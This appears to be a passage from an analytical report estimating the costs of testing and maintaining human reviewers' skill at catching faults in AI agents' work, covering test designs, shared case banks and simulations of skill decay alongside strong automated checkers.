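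The company will also have to discard some cases. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a largely automated process that turned real coding sessions into test tasks for AI systems. Of 338 suitable sessions, 242 produced a usable task. If the company lost cases at the same rate after spending three hours on each, it would spend 4.2 hours per usable case. Automation could reduce the human work. The process in the paper used about 428 hours of computer processing for all 242 tasks. But people would still have to adjudicate the cases, and an AI system might not plant the kinds of faults it tends to overlook.

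Hours are easier to compare than prices. *GDPval* (2025), which compares AI systems with professionals on realistic tasks, estimates that an expert review takes 109 minutes and costs $86, or about $47 an hour. At that rate, the company's 800 hours would cost about $38,000 and 2,027 hours would cost about $96,000. These figures use median wages across many occupations and leave out an employer's other costs. The legal experts who worked on *LexPilot* charged $15 an hour.

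*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that reviewing GDPval's 1,320 tasks while building them cost at least $566,296, or about $429 per task. The estimate assumes that each task received five 109-minute reviews, about nine hours in total, and the paper reports only low to medium confidence in it. Still, it suggests that careful checking alone can cost more than the company has allowed for both building and checking a case.

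### Delays, administration and staff reactions

While reviewers take a test, their ordinary work has to wait. *Counting the Bandages* uses GDPval's times to estimate how much this could matter. An expert needs 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 to review an AI system's attempt. Even if the AI worked instantly and never made a mistake, someone who reviewed every result could finish tasks only about 3.7 times as fast as by hand. An hour of review can therefore clear up to about 3.7 hours of work done by hand. If the invented company's reviewers were already fully occupied and these times applied to them, 320 hours of testing could delay work that would take nearly 1,200 hours by hand.

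The company can limit the delay by testing a few people at a time, though answers then have more time to spread among the staff. Letting agents' work through without review on test days would be worse, because it would remove the protection the tests are meant to check.

Testing is a bigger burden on people who review only part of the time. Monperrus reports that developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on code review, which would be 160 to 240 hours a year at the company. Two eight-hour tests would equal 7 to 10% of that. A full day of judging is also unlike their normal work. At the startup described in *Who Approved This?* (2026), engineers gave a median of 6.5 approvals on days when they approved anything. Someone who has to give 80 verdicts in a day may tire and miss faults as a result, so the company should split each test into shorter sessions.

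A coordinator also has to schedule the sessions, protect the cases and calculate the results. If this takes two weeks per round, the total rises from 800 to 960 hours, or 3.0% of the team's time. Refresher training and the weekly records that reviewers judge without the assistant take additional time. Comprehension audits need far more work per examination. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 examinations would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of staff time.

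The effect on staff is the hardest part to estimate. Many American doctors have long faced tests with consequences because they must keep renewing their specialty certification. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* cites an analysis of 33 studies, of which 16 linked the certification program to better outcomes, 14 found no link and 3 linked it to worse ones. The studies were too weak to establish whether the program improves outcomes, and many doctors remain skeptical. Reviewers may be equally skeptical if they give up two days a year and nothing changes afterwards.

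If a low score can damage someone's career, reviewers also have a reason to share answers or to reject anything doubtful. But knowing they will be tested could make them more careful at work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. The company could keep some of this benefit without threatening anyone's job by having reviewers explain a few verdicts to a colleague.

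Smaller tests may be easier to accept. According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, American medical boards are replacing an examination every six to ten years with much more frequent assessments that also help doctors learn. The company could give reviewers ten cases a week for eight weeks. This would take the same number of hours, but answers could leak over the two months, and the early cases would give reviewers practice for the later ones.

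### Cheaper designs

The company could save time in several ways, but each would leave it unable to answer some question that the full test can answer:

| Design | Hours a year | What the company could no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Full test | 800 | |
| Planted cases in the ordinary queue | 130 | What reviewers can do under controlled conditions |
| Full test for ten reviewers chosen at random | 640 | Whether any of the other ten is weak |
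| Half the cases for everyone, with only a team result | 640 | Whether any particular reviewer is weak |
| Adaptive test | 1,060 | How everyone does on the same cases |
| Case bank shared by four companies | 440 | How reviewers do on their own agents' work |

**Planted cases in the queue.** Each reviewer judges ten records a week without the assistant, and the company already plants a fault in one of them every two weeks, or 26 a year. Building the 26 cases takes 78 hours and judging them takes 52. The total of 130 hours is low partly because the company counts the other unaided records as practice. Reviewers judge about 9,900 of those a year, and if each took two minutes longer without the assistant, they would add about 330 hours.

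This design best predicts how well reviewers do ordinary work, but a low score is hard to explain. A reviewer might have missed a fault because she was busy that week, and the surrounding work may have changed since the previous year. To measure reviewers' false-alarm rate, the company would also have to recheck the live tasks they reject.

Testing ten reviewers instead of twenty saves only 160 hours, because the company still has to build all the cases. It also lowers the chance of detecting a 0.32 fall in the team's average d′, from 82% to a little over 50%. Testing a sample makes more sense in a large organization. With 400 reviewers, a full test twice a year would take 6,400 hours of their time, while testing 40 of them would take 640.

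The sample has to be random, and participation shouldn't be optional. *Experiences with a self-test for Dutch breast screening radiologists* (2014) reports that 110 of 144 invited radiologists completed a test of 60 mammograms. The other 34 may have been less skilled or may just have been busier.

Reporting only a team result doesn't save time by itself, but it lets the company give each reviewer fewer cases. If everyone on a team of twenty judges 40 of the 80 cases in each round, the testing takes about as much total time as having ten people judge all 80, and luck affects the result about as much. Including everyone is the better choice because the result doesn't depend on which ten people the company picks. Reviewers may also find it less threatening. The company should still include a few glaring faults so that it notices if somebody is approving nearly everything.

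**Adaptive tests.** An adaptive test, in which a computer chooses each case based on the reviewer's earlier answers, isn't worth building for twenty people. Strong reviewers would spend less time on easy cases, and if the test halved the number of cases each reviewer judged, it would save 160 hours. But the company would need enough cases at every level of difficulty, and building 300 cases instead of 160 would add 420 hours. Estimating each case's difficulty accurately would also require many more test-takers than the company has.

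If four companies of the same size shared a bank of 160 cases and split the work of building it, each would spend 120 hours instead of 480. The breast-screening scheme PERFORMS works in a similar way. Several UK screening centers send in difficult, anonymized cases each year, and expert radiologists judge how hard and suitable they are. Participants can compare their decisions with the experts' as soon as they finish, and later receive anonymous national results.

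A bank of test cases can also be used to score AI systems as well as people. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, an AI system read 600 PERFORMS cases that people had judged over more than a decade. Companies could likewise score their AI assistants on shared cases.

However, companies would have to remove trade secrets and customer data from the records, which could use up much of the saving. A single leak would spoil the cases for everyone. Reviewers would also judge unfamiliar software written by other companies' agents, so a low score might reflect missing background knowledge. Sharing is still the most attractive way to save if the company can find suitable partners, because it keeps the controlled test and the individual results. The company could add ten of its own cases to each round to check how well the shared results apply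 to its agents.

### Why a better assistant can make it rational to let skill lapse

Testing measures the reviewers' skill, but maintaining it also requires practice and training. Gan and Gan show that an organization could account for all the harm from missed errors and still choose to let its reviewers lose most of this skill. A better automated checker makes that choice more likely.

The reason is that human skill prevents fewer errors when the checker already catches nearly everything. Suppose reviewers' skill rises from 2 to 3, measured in squared d′ above that of an untrained person. With Gan and Gan's settings, the improvement has these effects:

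| Checker | Errors missed at skill 2 | Errors missed at skill 3 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not working | 55.8% | 43.7% | 12 points |
| Weak | 31.7% | 24.2% | 7.5 points |
| Strong | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1 points |

Training prevents almost no errors alongside a strong checker, even if the same training would prevent many alongside a weak one. The training would still help if the strong checker failed, but the organization has to weigh that benefit against the cost of training during the years the checker works.

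The three organizations in Gan and Gan's cost-minimizing simulation differed only in the quality of their checkers. After a long spell with a working checker, they had reached these positions when it failed:

| Checker | Routine practice kept | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
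| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organization with the strongest checker still trained its people a little, but when the checker failed, they were not much better than untrained people, who would catch 12.6% of errors. Training so little was nevertheless rational by the organization's own measure, because over a long period that included failures, it missed 8.8% of errors, while the organization with the weakest checker missed 15.0%. It did worse only during the failures, when it missed 41.3% of errors and the organization with the weakest checker missed 23.0%.

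These results depend on assumptions that Gan and Gan chose for illustration and did not estimate from real organizations:

- The checker is out of action 20% of the time, and an average failure lasts about eight periods.
- People lose 15% of their skill each period, and new training helps from the next period.
- Reviewers reject 5% of sound work.
- Errors are equally common whether or not the checker works.
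- Managers know the chance of failure and how fast skill fades, and everyone notices a failure immediately.
- People and the checker provide independent evidence.

Some of these assumptions make the outcome look better than it might be in practice. The invented company expects retraining to start helping after three quarters, so it would recover more slowly than the simulated organizations. Few companies would tolerate an assistant that was unavailable a fifth of the time, and rarer failures would give managers even less reason to pay for practice. The simulation also leaves out failures that nobody notices, which may be the bigger danger for people overseeing AI.

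The result can also reverse if people and the assistant make each other's evidence more useful, because a better assistant would then make expertise more valuable.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) studies a related decision, how much work a company leaves to people as AI improves. It distinguishes progress in capability (how good the system's work is when it functions) from progress in reliability (how often it functions). In the model, greater reliability makes human skill less necessary as a fallback. But people may learn most from a system that usually works and occasionally fails, so greater reliability can either raise or lower the amount of work left to them.

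Their model also suggests that staff turnover affects who gets to practice. If workers can't easily leave, a company gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most room to improve. If they can, it may give more practice to highly skilled workers, because the chance to build valuable skills helps attract them. A company that needs every reviewer to meet a minimum standard therefore shouldn't let competition for staff decide who practices.

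### The cost of a guaranteed minimum

An organization can avoid the worst outcome by requiring its people to be able to catch a certain share of errors whenever the checker fails. Gan and Gan calculated the cost of a 50% minimum for organizations that start with enough skill to meet it. The costs include practice, training and the expected harm from missed errors, in the model's own units:

| Checker | Cost per period without a minimum | Extra cost of the 50% minimum |
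|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 1.835 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 1.203 | 0 |
| Strongest | 0.701 | 0.106 |

The first two organizations would keep enough skill without the minimum. For the one with the strongest checker, the minimum adds about 15% to total cost, bringing it to 0.807, which is still less than half the total cost for the organization with the weakest checker. In this simulation, an organization can therefore adopt the better checker, maintain its people's skill and still have a much lower total cost than with the weakest checker.

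The 15% can't be compared with the invented company's 2.5% for testing, because one is a share of simulated costs and the other a share of working hours. The company would also have to do testing as well as practice and training. Its minimum, catching 70% of faults while rejecting 10% of sound tasks, requires somewhat more skill than the simulated one (3.01 compared with 2.46 on Gan and Gan's scale), so meeting it would add more than 15% for an organization with the strongest checker.

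Organizations that don't bear all the harm from their mistakes have less reason to pay. With the intermediate checker, an organization that bore all the harm caught 50% of errors when the checker first failed, while one that bore 30% of the harm caught 23%. Requiring a catch rate of at least 50% added no cost for the first organization but added 0.117 per period for the second. An organization that bears only part of the harm is therefore unlikely to adopt the minimum unless a customer, insurer or regulator requires it.
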